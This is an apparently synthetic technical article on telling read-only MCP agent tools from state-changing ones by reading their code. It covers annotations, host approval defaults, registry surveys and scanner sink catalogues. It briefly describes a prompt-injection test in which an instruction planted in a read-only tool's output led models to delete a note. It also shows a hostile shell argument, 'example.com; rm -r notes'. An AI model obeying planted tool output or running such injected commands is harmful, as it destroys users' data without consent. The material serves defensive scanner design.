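# Static analysis of agent tool code: telling read-only tools from tools that change state

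## Agent tools and what a read-only label is used for

Static analysis of agent tool code means reading the source of an AI agent's tools, without running them, to work out what they can do. An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act, such as by looking up a record, editing a file or sending an email. It acts by calling tools, which are ordinary functions written by a developer. The model picks a tool by name and chooses the arguments. Some tools only read, while others change state, meaning that a call alters data or systems, or sends something to other people. Software that decides whether to ask a person before a call goes through has to distinguish the two kinds in advance, and it usually has to rely on a label written by the tool's developer.

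### How a model's request becomes a function call

Most of the evidence on these labels concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which servers offer tools to AI applications. The server holds the tool's code. The host is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant or a chat program. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host as running several clients, each connected to exactly one server. Clients and servers exchange messages using JSON-RPC, a convention for calling functions in another program by sending it JSON text. The server may run on the user's machine or remotely.

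Here is a small server with one tool, in Python:

```python
from mcp.server import MCPServer
from mcp.types import ToolAnnotations
from pathlib import Path

mcp = MCPServer("Notes")

@mcp.tool(annotations=ToolAnnotations(read_only_hint=True))
def read_note(title: str) -> str:
    """Return the text of one note."""
    return Path("notes", f"{title}.txt").read_text()
```

The line that starts with `@mcp.tool` registers the function as a tool. The guide to the protocol's Python software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, explains where the rest comes from: the kit takes the tool's name from the function's name, the description from the docstring (the quoted sentence under the first line), and the permitted arguments from the type hints. (Version 1 of the kit called the server class `FastMCP`, so code from that period shows the older name.) From those ten lines the server produces a definition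 roughly like this:

```json
{
  "name": "read_note",
  "description": "Return the text of one note.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "title": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["title"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) describes this exchange. The client sends a `tools/list` request, the server returns its tool definitions, and the host makes them available to the model. If the user asks what the note about the boiler contains, the model picks `read_note` and supplies "boiler" as the title. The client then sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument. The server checks the argument against the input schema, runs the function and returns the text, which the host passes to the model.

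The host and the model receive the tool's name, a one-sentence description in English, a list of parameters and whatever the developer put in the annotations field, but not the body of the function. If the developer added a line that deletes the file after reading it, the definition above would stay the same.

### The four annotations

An annotation is an optional field in which a server declares how a tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had four behavioural annotations since its March 2025 revision. A post on the MCP blog lists them with their defaults and gives an example of how a client could use each.

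| Annotation | Value to assume if absent | What "true" means | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | The tool does not modify its environment | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | true | The tool may make destructive changes, beyond merely adding things | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | false | A repeat call with the same arguments has no further effect | Retry after a failure |
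| `openWorldHint` | true | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, such as the web | Check the output for untrusted content |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only when `readOnlyHint` is false. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference for the protocol's C# SDK, defines a read-only tool most fully, as one that does not create, update or delete data in any system and has no side effects beyond the computing resources it uses.

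The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. A client that follows them assumes that a tool without annotations changes state, may do so destructively, is unsafe to repeat, and interacts with outside entities. It therefore treats an unannotated weather lookup the same way as a tool that drops a database.

All four annotations are hints, and the protocol does not check them. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, and the Model Context Protocol schema adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. This rule was a compromise. During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, wondered how a client could use a flag it knows it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers.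 The specification kept the fields, called them hints and left each client to decide how much weight to give them.

The rule does not define what makes a server trusted. The same blog post reports that most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. If so, the rule has little effect in practice, because installing a server is enough for its labels to be trusted.

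### What depends on the label

Confirmation prompts are the most common use of annotations today, according to the Model Context Protocol post. A host may let a read-only tool from a trusted server run immediately but hold a destructive one until the user approves it. A policy engine can also use annotations to enforce rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". Other uses remain mostly hypothetical. The post reports finding no MCP client that lets users filter tools by annotation. The closest feature in production is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users enable.

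Omitting the read-only label from a tool that only reads makes the user click once more than necessary. Labeling a tool that deletes files `readOnlyHint: true` is worse, because the host may then run it without asking anyone.

How much this matters depends on the host. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how 41 open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents) handle an ordinary MCP tool call by default, in a fresh interactive installation or in a kit's minimal documented use. An AI coding agent traced the call's path through each host's source code. A second agent from a different vendor retraced 20 of the hosts and reached the same outcome on all of them.

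Seven of the 41 hosts prompt the user for approval, among them VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed and Crush. VS Code skips its prompt for tools labelled read-only and for servers that run in a sandbox (a restricted environment). Thirty-two hosts have no approval step, including all 16 kits and applications such as Cline, LibreChat and n8n. Qwen Code uses a language-model classifier to decide on approval. Codex CLI prompts unless a tool's annotations declare it non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world (confined to a fixed domain). A destructive hint changed nothing in the 39 hosts other than Codex CLI and Qwen Code, because the hosts that prompt would have done so anyway and the others ignore the hint.

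Live runs on seven of the hosts mostly confirmed the findings from reading their source code. Yao and colleagues built a stub server whose `delete_note` tool had a destructive annotation and no other safeguard, then asked each host to delete a note. Opencode and four agent kits deleted it without a confirmation prompt. In interactive use, Crush and Codex CLI showed a dialog before any call reached the server.

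The researchers then tried prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads. They put an instruction to delete a second note in the output of `list_notes`, a tool that is in fact read-only. Across the four kits and five low-cost models, all 180 deletions that a model attempted on this server succeeded. One of the five models never attempted any, so the note survived in its runs, but neither the kits nor the server would have prevented the deletion.

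Servers rarely ask for confirmation when the host does not. Yao and colleagues estimate, from a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official MCP registry, that 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval 82–95%) have no confirmation step of their own.

The read-only label probably has little effect at present, since only two of these hosts use annotations in their default rules. It matters more for what hosts could do with it. Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their coded sample with each host and found that a call would run with no enforced approval in 74.9% of the pairs. If every host prompted for approval except where annotations declare a tool read-only or non-destructive, that share would drop to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve tools whose annotations wrongly declare them safe. Including the destructive tools that the researchers' scanner missed raises the 5.4%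 to at least 10.6%.

Such a rule would produce many more prompts. Among tools that the scanner flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%. Accurate read-only labels on harmless tools are the obvious way to reduce that share.

These are defaults in popular open-source projects, and users and developers can change them. Twelve of the 16 kits offer an approval option or a hook that runs before each call, though a developer who switches one on still has to decide which tools it should stop. Closed products look somewhat stricter. Adding seven of them, judged by documentation alone, lowered the unapproved share among applications from 60.7% to 47.5%.

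### What servers declare

Two studies from 2026 counted annotations on tools that servers offer. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a snapshot of the official registry in July and sent a `tools/list` request to all 9,234 remote servers in it, without calling any tools. About half of the servers returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools, and 26.0% of those had no annotation.

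That figure makes annotations look more widespread than they are, because one publisher supplies 45.0% of the tools and sets all four fields on every one. Without that publisher, 47.2% of tools have no annotation. The most common combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when that publisher is excluded.

Many of the fields that servers fill in carry no information. `destructiveHint` appears on 65.8% of tools, but most of these tools are also labelled read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools have a `destructiveHint` that applies, and 3.1% are labelled destructive. Excluding the large publisher barely changes either figure.

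Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 servers that run on the user's own machine and are published on npm, the JavaScript package registry. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairs or credentials. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotation. Measured the same way, the share was 41.5% for a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so studies that sample well-known servers will tend to overstate annotation coverage.

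Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and the other 122 had none. Developers seem to decide once per project whether to annotate, or to inherit that choice from a template. The values may still be set tool by tool, since Trofimov and Novikov found that 76.7% of the multi-tool servers with annotations have different combinations of values for different tools.

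The 47.2% and 58.8% figures don't conflict, because one study covers remote servers and the other covers local npm packages. Both studies recorded what servers declare without examining what the functions do. A tool without annotations may be a harmless lookup, and a tool with `readOnlyHint: true` may write to disk. Filling in a missing label or checking an existing one therefore requires more than the tool's definition, and if the source code is public, the obvious place to look is the function itself.

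### Terms for reading code

Static analysis means examining a program's source, without running it, to learn how it could behave. A static scanner for tools might find that the body of `read_note` has a call that reads a file and none that writes one, and classify the tool as read-only. Running the tool would show only what it does for one title on one machine. The source also shows branches that no test run reaches, though it may not show which of them a real call would take.

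A syntax tree is the structured form a parser produces from source text. The tree for `read_note` has a node for the function, below that a node for the `return` statement, and below that a node for the call to `read_text`. A scanner can search the tree for calls alone because a call is a distinct kind of node. A text search for `unlink`, Python's method for deleting a file, would also match the word in a comment or a docstring.

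A call graph has a point for each function and an arrow from one function to another if the first may call the second. Suppose `read_note` called a helper, `log_access`, which appends a line to a file. The body of `read_note` would still contain no write, but the call graph would show that it may call a function that does write.

A scanner gives a false positive when it flags a read-only tool as state-changing, and a false negative when it passes a state-changing tool as read-only. For a host that relies on the result, a false positive causes a needless prompt and a false negative causes a missing one. False negatives can be common. The scanner that Yao and colleagues used to find destructive tools missed 83% of them in the repositories where the researchers checked.

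Precision is the share of flagged tools that actually change state, and recall is the share of state-changing tools that the scanner flags. Suppose 50 of 200 tools change state, and a scanner flags 60 tools, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. It labels the other 140 tools read-only, but 10 of them change state, so about 7% of its read-only labels are wrong. A scanner that flagged all 200 tools would have 100% recall but only 25% precision. MCP's default for tools without annotations has the same effect as flagging them all, so it misses no state-changing tools but gives a host no way to decide which prompts to skip.

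## What counts as changing state

Computing a scanner's precision or recall requires knowing which tools actually change state, and for many tools that depends on the definition. An effect is any interaction between a call and the world outside its own computation, including reading a file or fetching a web page. A tool changes state if at least one of its effects alters data, systems or what other people have received.

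### Four kinds of effect

Two categories are enough for a host that only has to decide whether to prompt the user. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) use four in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, each with a rule for the agent. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office assistant and online shop in which every tool declares its effect, partly to train small language models to ask before doing something irreversible.

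| Effect | Meaning | Examples | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip the call if the value is already known |
| Read | Looks at state without changing it | Find events, get an order | Don't repeat it unless a write came in between |
| Write | Changes state in a way that someone can correct later | Create or move an event, add to a cart | First read the state it changes |
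| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email, place an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

The state-changing tools are the write and destructive ones.

Kovalenko and Redchych classify a tool as destructive based on its consequences rather than its mechanism. Sending an email is destructive because no later call can change the fact that the recipients have read it, even though sending, like saving a draft, only adds a message to a mailbox. Tools that reach other people in any other way are also destructive, as are tools that delete data or move money.

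Other guides define "destructive" differently. The Model Context Protocol post contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. Taken literally, that makes sending an email non-destructive, because it only adds something, and moving a calendar event destructive, because it replaces the old time, even though the user can move the event back. Under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which cover everything listed in the ChatGPT directory, irreversible sends and overwriting are both destructive, and the possibility of undoing an action does not by itself make it non-destructive. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asks for the destructive hint on any tool that modifies or deletes data. Claude always prompts before calling such a tool, so the definition affects how many dialogs its users see.

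Source code is better evidence of whether a tool writes or only reads than of whether its writes are destructive. A deletion may be visible in the code, but whether anyone can reverse it depends on backups and on what other tools exist. The annotations don't help because, as Trofimov and Novikov point out, none of the four fields specifies how to compensate for a call.

### Properties that are easy to confuse with it

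People often confuse changing state with four other properties. A tool is non-idempotent if repeating a call has a further effect, privileged if it runs with rights that an ordinary user lacks, vulnerable if it has a security flaw, and malicious if its author means harm.

| Property | Changes state without the property | Has the property without changing state |
|---|---|---|
| Not idempotent | Cancel an order | No such tool |
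| Privileged | Add a line to the user's own notes | Read the payroll file as administrator |
| Vulnerable | Delete a note after validating its ID | Search the web with certificate checks switched off |
| Malicious | Delete the note that the user named | Return a note with hidden instructions to the model added |

A tool that never changes state is idempotent by definition, because calling it twice leaves the same state as calling it once. This is true even of a stock-price tool, which may return a different answer each time, because idempotence depends on the state left behind rather than the answer returned.

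Many idempotent tools change state, so a scanner that took "safe to retry" to mean "read-only" would misclassify them. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran all 128 functions from the multi-turn part of a widely used function-calling benchmark in the benchmark's own simulators and compared the state before and after. Of these functions, 49 write, and only 16 of those are not idempotent. Deleting a file counts as idempotent because the second attempt fails harmlessly. HTTP has the same distinction, and MDN's *Idempotent* lists DELETE among the idempotent methods.

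Security scanners look for vulnerabilities, which is a separate matter from whether a tool changes state. *ToFu* (2026), a study of flaws in MCP servers, reports alerts on three servers, including one for searching academic papers, for problems such as disabled certificate validation and incomplete URL checks. A search with those flaws is insecure but still read-only.

A tool meant only to read can change state if a flaw lets an argument do more than the developer intended. For example, a `ping_host` tool might paste a host name into a shell command. It only reads if the argument is just a host name, so passing `example.com; rm -r notes` would make it delete the `notes` folder.

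An undisclosed write isn't necessarily malicious, since the developer may have forgotten to update the tool's description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) looks for mismatches between the description given to the model and what the tool's code does. A tool named `delete_note` that deletes notes would pass that check and still change state.

### Hard cases

"State-changing" can be defined strictly, to cover any change anywhere, or practically, to cover only changes that the user would care about. The two definitions differ mostly on incidental effects, which are changes a tool makes while doing something else.

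| Case | Strict reading | Practical reading |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup writes an entry to an audit log | Changes state | Read-only |
| A mail fetch marks messages as read | Changes state | Changes state |
| A lookup fills a cache | Changes state | Read-only |
| A tool writes a temporary file | Changes state | Read-only, if the tool removes the file |
| A query incurs a charge | Changes state | Changes state, if the user pays for it |
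| A read sends private data to another party | Changes state | Changes state, and destructively |

According to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, an HTTP method is safe if it leads to a read-only operation, even if the server logs the request or keeps statistics on it. The test is whether the client asked for a change. If writing to an audit log counted as changing state, nearly every remote tool would be state-changing, because nearly every web server keeps an access log, and the label would be of no use to a host.

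The client's request is a poor guide to whether the mail fetch changes state, though. The user only wanted to see some messages, but the fetch marked them as read, so a person who treats unread mail as a to-do list has lost part of the list. The fetch is a write rather than a destructive change, as long as someone can work out which messages to mark as unread again.

Someone has to decide that writing to a cache doesn't count as changing state. In the benchmark that Kovalenko and Redchych labelled, `get_flight_cost` stores a price quote that `book_flight` later uses. They left that quote out of their before-and-after comparison, along with random-number generators, a clock stamp and a description string. If they had included it, their rule would have classified a price lookup as a write. Leaving it out seems right, but it was a human judgment in an otherwise automatic procedure. IETF's *The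 HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft web standard for sending queries, makes a similar allowance. A query must leave the resource it addresses unchanged, but the server may create new resources to hold the response.

A before-and-after comparison will not detect a temporary file that the tool deletes before returning. If the file stays on disk, the tool has persisted an artifact, and OpenAI does not allow the read-only label for tools that do so. A developer forum post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, describes a case between these two. OpenAI had rejected the developer's submission because some annotations did not appear to match the tools' behaviour. The developer suspected that the cause was a tool marked read-only that opens a session on the server, which the server regularly clears. The rejection did not name the tool, so the suspicion may be wrong, but a developer could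 reasonably label that tool either way.

Whether a charge counts as changing state is a matter of degree. The four-way scale classes moving money as destructive, which clearly covers a property search that bills the user $30 per report. Read literally, it also covers a weather lookup that costs the developer a fraction of a cent. The protocol's C# reference exempts the computing resources a tool uses, which plausibly covers the weather lookup but not the property report.

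The last case is the most serious and the easiest to miss. If a tool reads a contact list and sends it to an analytics company, the user's data is unchanged, but the company now has a copy that the user can't get back. What counts as private is again a matter of degree, since a web search also sends the user's words to someone else. OpenAI allows the read-only label for web search and asks for `openWorldHint: true` to record that the tool reaches outside systems.

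An agent can also leak private data by combining two tools. If it can search email and fetch arbitrary web addresses, it can put the contents of a message into an address it fetches. According to the Model Context Protocol post, an email search is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, and annotations on one tool can't show what other tools the agent has.

### One label for many calls

A label describes a tool, whereas an effect belongs to a single call. The difference is plainest in a tool that accepts free text:

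```python
@mcp.tool()
def run_sql(query: str) -> list:
    """Run one SQL statement on the shop's database."""
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

SQL is the standard language for querying and changing databases. The function has the same body on every call, but it can have any of the four effects depending on the argument.

| Argument | Effect of the call |
|---|---|
| `SELECT 2 + 2` | Pure |
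| `SELECT total FROM orders WHERE id = 7` | Read |
| `UPDATE orders SET address = '4 Mill Lane' WHERE id = 7` | Write |
| `DROP TABLE orders` | Destructive |

The state of the database matters as well. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7` changes nothing if there is no order 7.

A host needs the label before it knows the argument, so the label has to cover the worst case. With the effects ranked from pure (lowest) to destructive (highest), that gives

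label(tool) = the maximum of effect(tool, *a*, *s*) over all permitted arguments *a* and all states *s*

and `run_sql` is destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych apply the same logic when they call a function a write if any successful call changed the state. The rule is lopsided. One call that changes something settles the matter, while any number of harmless calls leaves open that the next one will write. They gathered 5,188 recorded runs and 2,041 successful test calls to cover their 128 functions, and even so they classed one weather lookup as a read only because 82 failed calls had changed nothing.

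The worst-case label is correct for `run_sql` but not very useful. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to it and 95 are plain `SELECT` queries. A host that prompts the user before each call to a destructive tool interrupts them 95 times unnecessarily. If the developer labels the tool read-only to avoid this, the other five calls run without a prompt. Precision and recall don't reveal the problem because they count tools rather than calls, so flagging `run_sql` counts as correct however few of its calls write anything.

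A single label also doesn't show which data a call touches. EffectWorld's tools declare this separately as a footprint, a pattern that is filled in with the call's arguments. The footprint of `update_event` is the one event whose ID is passed in the call. An argument that is unknown at the time of analysis becomes a wildcard, so the footprint of `run_sql` before the call would be the whole database, because its argument determines which data it touches.

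Both large directories reject such tools. Anthropic rejects a catch-all `api_request` tool whose method parameter allows both reading and writing, and requires separate tools for the two. Explaining the difference in the tool's description isn't enough. OpenAI likewise forbids a generic executor that gives access to operations not individually listed for review. A developer could split `run_sql` into `query_orders` and `change_orders`, but `query_orders` would deserve a read-only label only if something stops it from writing, such as a database login without write permission. If it still passes free text to the same connection, it can do everything `run_sql` could.

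### What a labelling guide has to settle

These choices can move results a long way. Kovalenko and Redchych counted the destructive calls that Claude Haiku 5.5 made beyond those the tasks required. With one annotator's labels the count was 70, and with the final labels, which treat a function as destructive if any of four annotators did, it was 201. The model's runs were the same in both counts. The models' ranking hardly changed, but a scanner's precision and recall depend on individual labels, so whoever writes the labels has to state at least the following:

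- **Where the environment ends.** One version of the guidance from OpenAI reserves the read-only label for tools that change nothing outside the conversation. That leaves session state unclear. The `cd` command changes only the current folder of a session, and Kovalenko and Redchych cite an old label of `cd` as a write as an example of error, although their own rule makes it one.
- **Which incidental effects to ignore.** Logs, caches and temporary files each need a ruling, including what happens when a temporary file stays behind.
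- **Whether sending data or spending money counts.** If it does, the guide needs to say what data and how much money.
- **Which arguments and settings the label covers.** It could cover everything the input schema permits or only the intended use, and under the second option `ping_host` is read-only in spite of its flaw. The same goes for a tool that can write only if the user supplies a login with write permission.
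- **Where destructive begins, if the scanner reports it.** The four annotators split evenly on overwriting a file, removing an empty directory and filing a support ticket.

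## Classifying a function from the calls in its own body

The simplest way to apply a guide's definition of changing state to source code is to look for calls that change state. A body-only scan compares every call in a tool's function with a list of sinks, which are calls that write, delete, run commands or code, or send something. If any call matches, the scan labels the tool state-changing. It does not check the code inside the functions that the tool calls.

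### The algorithm

The scan finds the registered tools, parses their functions and resolves import aliases. It then looks up each call in the catalogue and uses the matches to assign a label.

```
for each source file:
    tree    = parse(file)
    aliases = read the import statements      # "import os as o" gives o -> os

    for each tool registered in tree:
        body     = the function that handles the tool
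        findings = empty list

        for each call in body:
            name     = full name of the call, with aliases replaced
            category = look up (name, arguments) in the catalogue
            if there is a category:
                add (category, name, line number) to findings

        if findings is empty:
            label = "read-only"
        else:
            label = "state-changing"
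        report tool, label, findings
```

Take this file:

```python
import os as o

@mcp.tool()
def delete_note(title: str) -> str:
    """Delete one note."""
    o.remove(f"notes/{title}.txt")
    return "Deleted"
```

The body of `delete_note` has one call, `o.remove`. The import statement binds `o` to `os`, so the call's full name is `os.remove`, which the catalogue lists as a delete. The scan reports `delete_note` as state-changing because of a delete on line 6.

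Without the alias step, the scan would look up `o.remove` and might find nothing. The documentation for mcp-scan, a security scanner for MCP servers, gives `import os as o; o.system()` under *Known Limitations* as an example of code the scanner does not detect. Version 0.2 of *diplomat-agent*, a scanner for Python agents, did not resolve aliases either.

The loop visits calls in every branch of the function, including one that runs only if the argument `dry_run` is false. This fits the worst-case rule for labels, because some permitted argument will usually make that branch run.

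The "read-only" label has much weaker support than the "state-changing" label. A function is labelled "state-changing" because its body contains a call listed in the catalogue, which anyone can look up. It is labelled "read-only" when nothing in its body matches the catalogue, so a function that adds two numbers gets the same label as one that calls ten unlisted functions.

A scanner can also label a function as pure, read, write or destructive by keeping the most serious match. It then also needs a list of calls that read, to separate reads from pure computation, but a host doesn't need that distinction to decide whether to prompt.

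### Finding the tools

A scanner can't label a tool that it doesn't find, and developers register tools in many ways. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, extracted tool definitions from MCP projects in seven programming languages and identified 56 registration patterns. Here are some of the Python and TypeScript ones:

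| Form | Example | Where the body is |
|---|---|---|
| Python decorator | `@mcp.tool()` above `def read_file(path)` | Below the decorator |
| Python registration call | `mcp.add_tool(read_file)` | In the function that the call names |
| TypeScript inline callback | `s.registerTool("read_file", {...}, async ({path}) => {...})` | Inside the registration call |
| TypeScript bound method | `s.registerTool("read_file", {...}, svc.read_file.bind(svc))` | In a method, possibly in another file |
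| Python low-level handler | `@server.call_tool()` above one function for all tools | In the branch for that tool's name |

In a low-level handler, all the server's tools share one function, so a scanner that treats this function as a single body gives every tool the label of the riskiest one. Tang and colleagues' analysers follow the branch for each tool name. Version 0.5 of *diplomat-agent* detects the shared function but only issues a warning, because it can't yet tell the tools apart.

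General-purpose code scanners cover less of this variety. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), a manual study of 200 MCP projects, reports that the commercial scanner Snyk Code recognises MCP tools mainly when they use simple declarations such as those of FastMCP, a popular Python framework.

Yao and colleagues used a scanner that recognises decorators, calls such as `registerTool` and `addTool`, and objects with a name and an input schema. In 40 repositories whose tools two language models listed in full, they counted 319 destructive tools. The scanner didn't extract 131 of them, and it extracted another 134 but didn't flag them. Many of these 265 missed tools came from framework wrappers or tables of definitions.

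We can learn little about sink matching from those 134, because this scanner doesn't use sinks. It flags a tool if the name contains a verb such as `delete` or `send`, if the developer has annotated it as destructive, if the description says the action is permanent, or if the code has a confirmation step. A tool with none of these signs passes, even if its body changes state.

A scanner can also mistake other functions for tools. In a project that imports no agent framework, `@app.task` looks like a tool decorator but usually marks a background job for Celery, a task-queue library. *kiff-scan*, another scanner for Python agent code, has a rule to ignore it.

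### Typical sinks

Most catalogues contain calls like these, under various category names:

| Category | Python | JavaScript and TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Write | `open(path, "w")`, `Path.write_text()`, `session.commit()` | `fs.writeFile()`, `prisma.order.update()` |
| Delete | `os.remove()`, `shutil.rmtree()`, `session.delete()` | `fs.unlink()`, `fs.rm()`, `prisma.order.delete()` |
| Shell | `subprocess.run()`, `os.system()` | `child_process.exec()`, `child_process.spawn()` |
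| Code evaluation | `eval()`, `exec()` | `eval()`, `new Function()` |
| Mail | `smtplib.SMTP.send_message()`, `ses.send_email()` | `transporter.sendMail()`, `sgMail.send()` |

Looking up a name in this table can give the wrong classification because different functions can share a name, and because the same function can do different things depending on its arguments.

### Writes

Python's `open()` can read or write, depending on its mode argument. The default, `"r"`, only reads. `"w"` creates the file or empties an existing one, `"a"` adds to the end, and `"x"` creates a file but fails if it already exists. A plus sign allows both reading and writing. The scan can therefore treat the call as a write if the mode contains `w`, `a`, `x` or `+`.

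To tell whether an `open` call reads or writes, the analyzer first has to find the mode. The mode is usually the second argument, but a developer can also write `mode="w"`, and in `Path("notes.txt").open("w")` it comes first. These cases are simple to handle once the code has been parsed. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, a scanner that instead searches the text for keywords and patterns such as `open(..., 'w')`. A text pattern has to allow separately for each way of writing the same call, including one that runs over two lines.

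If the mode is a variable, as in `open(path, mode)`, the scan should assume a write unless the body shows what the variable holds.

The `save()` method is harder to classify because its effect depends on the type of the object. Many projects use an ORM (object-relational mapper), a library that represents database rows as objects. In the ORM of Django, a Python web framework, `order.save()` writes a row to the database. In the image library Pillow, `image.save("thumb.png")` writes a file, while `image.save(buffer)` may write only to memory.

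Sometimes an analyzer can find an object's type in the function body, from a type hint or the line that created the object. The TypeScript version of diplomat-agent uses a simpler check. Its developer, Guarnelli, writes in *What I found scanning 3 AI agent codebases for unguarded tool calls* that it matches generic ORM methods such as `save()` and `create()` only in files that import an ORM. This check misses database models that a project re-exports from one of its own files.

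For the Python version, Guarnelli's *We Scanned 16 AI Agent Repos* attributes most false positives to `save()` calls that turned out to be configuration or file operations rather than database writes. These results misidentify the kind of write, but many would still be correct for deciding whether a tool is read-only, because saving a configuration file changes state.

Calls that change only the program's own memory are false positives. For example, `settings.update(theme="dark")` may change a Python dictionary that disappears when the function returns, but it has the same method name as a database update.

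Scanning for calls also produces false negatives, because not every write is a call. With Python's `shelve` module, which stores a dictionary in a file, the line `shelf[title] = text` saves an entry to disk. A scan that visits only calls misses it.

### Deletes

A catalogue entry that matches any method called `remove` or `delete` correctly flags `os.remove(path)`, which deletes a file, and JavaScript's `prisma.order.delete()`, which deletes a database row. It also flags `items.remove(path)`, which takes an item out of a list in memory, and JavaScript's `cache.delete(key)`, which may only remove a key from a `Map`, the language's built-in lookup table. Requiring the full name `os.remove` avoids the error with lists but doesn't help with database objects, whose variable names differ from project to project.

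Matching only part of a name adds false positives. An early pattern in the TypeScript scanner treated `delete()` as a database deletion if the object's name contained "db", so it flagged `SANDBOX_BACKEND_FACTORIES.delete()` because of the "db" in "sandbox". kiff-scan had a similar false match on `select_dropdown`, which contains "drop", and now compares whole words within a name. Guarnelli removed 39 false positives by matching `deploy` only as a complete call name, so that `getDeployStatus` no longer counted as publishing something.

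SQL needs a look at the argument, because most Python database libraries use `execute()` for every kind of statement.

| Call | What the scan can conclude |
|---|---|
| `db.execute("DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (n,))` | It deletes |
| `db.execute("SELECT deleted_at FROM orders")` | It reads, though a search for "delete" anywhere in the text would flag it |
| `db.execute(f"DELETE FROM {table}")` | It deletes, because the verb is in the fixed part of the string |
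| `db.execute(query)` | It depends on where `query` comes from |

When a call runs SQL held in a variable, the body may contain `query = "SELECT total FROM orders"` a few lines earlier, and the scan can substitute that text. If `query` is the tool's own argument, the scan should classify the function as state-changing.

Even fixed SQL text doesn't always show whether a query only reads. `SELECT archive_orders()` looks like a read, but it runs a function stored in the database, and that function could delete rows. In some databases, a statement that begins with `WITH` can end in a `DELETE`.

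Several security scanners miss some deletions because they also require that outside data can reach the dangerous call. *Agent Audit* (2026) lists `cursor.execute()` as a dangerous sink, but its data-flow check traces whether data such as the tool's arguments can reach it. kiff-scan likewise looks for arguments under the model's control. Suppose a tool `clear_notes()` takes no arguments and runs `DELETE FROM notes`. Every call deletes all the notes, but such a check misses it because no outside data reaches the sink. The condition is reasonable for finding tools that an attacker could steer, but a scanner that assigns read-only labels has to drop it.

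### Shell commands

`subprocess.run(["ls", folder])` lists a folder and `subprocess.run(["rm", "-r", folder])` deletes it, but both call the same sink. A catalogue that identifies sinks by function name alone flags both, which is safe but produces a false positive for every tool that wraps a harmless command.

If the program's name is a constant, the scan can classify the call more precisely by looking the name up in a separate list of programs. `ls` and `cat` only read, and `rm` deletes. The effects of other programs depend on their arguments. For example, `git log` shows history while `git push` publishes changes, and `find` only searches for files unless `-delete` is added.

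This only works if the code starts the program directly, without a shell. With `subprocess.run(f"ls {folder}", shell=True)`, Python passes the whole string to a shell, so the value of `folder` can add a second command, as with `ping_host` earlier. `["bash", "-c", command]` has the same problem, because bash runs whatever text `command` contains.

kiff-scan draws this line between a fixed program and an open-ended one. A fixed program with arguments from the model gets a low rating, and anything that goes through a shell or an interpreter such as `python3 -c` stays high. The rule limits what the model can run, but it doesn't separate reading from writing. The low group includes `rg`, which searches text, along with `git`.

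Method names can also be ambiguous. In JavaScript, `exec()` starts a command if it comes from the `child_process` module, but every regular expression also has an `exec()` method that searches a string. The TypeScript scanner at first flagged these searches as shell commands in any file that imported `child_process`. Fixing this removed 17 findings from the results for OpenClaw, one of the projects Guarnelli scanned. In Python, `run()` is ambiguous because agent libraries use `agent.run()` to start an agent. kiff-scan therefore flags such a call only if it belongs to a module that starts programs, such as `subprocess` or `os`, or sets `shell=True`.

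### Code evaluation

Python's built-in `eval()` takes a string and runs it as an expression. If the string comes from the model, the tool can do anything its process can do, so the worst-case label is destructive. Calling `eval()` on a constant such as `"2 + 2"` is harmless but rare, because the expression could be written directly in the code.

A text search for `eval(` also matches two common calls that are harmless. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, `model.eval()` switches a model from training to evaluation mode. `ast.literal_eval()` reads a string that contains plain data, such as a number or a list, and cannot call functions.

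In a syntax tree, the built-in is a bare name, while the other two calls are attributes of `model` and `ast`. Matching only the bare name removes both false positives but misses some real sinks. For example, `redis_client.eval(script)` sends a Redis database a script that can delete keys. That call needs its own catalogue entry, with a condition on the object's type or the file's imports.

In JavaScript, `new Function(code)` builds a function from a string. Widely used parsers give `new` expressions a different node type from calls, so a scanner that visits only call nodes will miss it.

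### Mail

Python's standard library sends mail through `smtplib`:

```python
with smtplib.SMTP("mail.example.com") as server:
    server.send_message(message)
```

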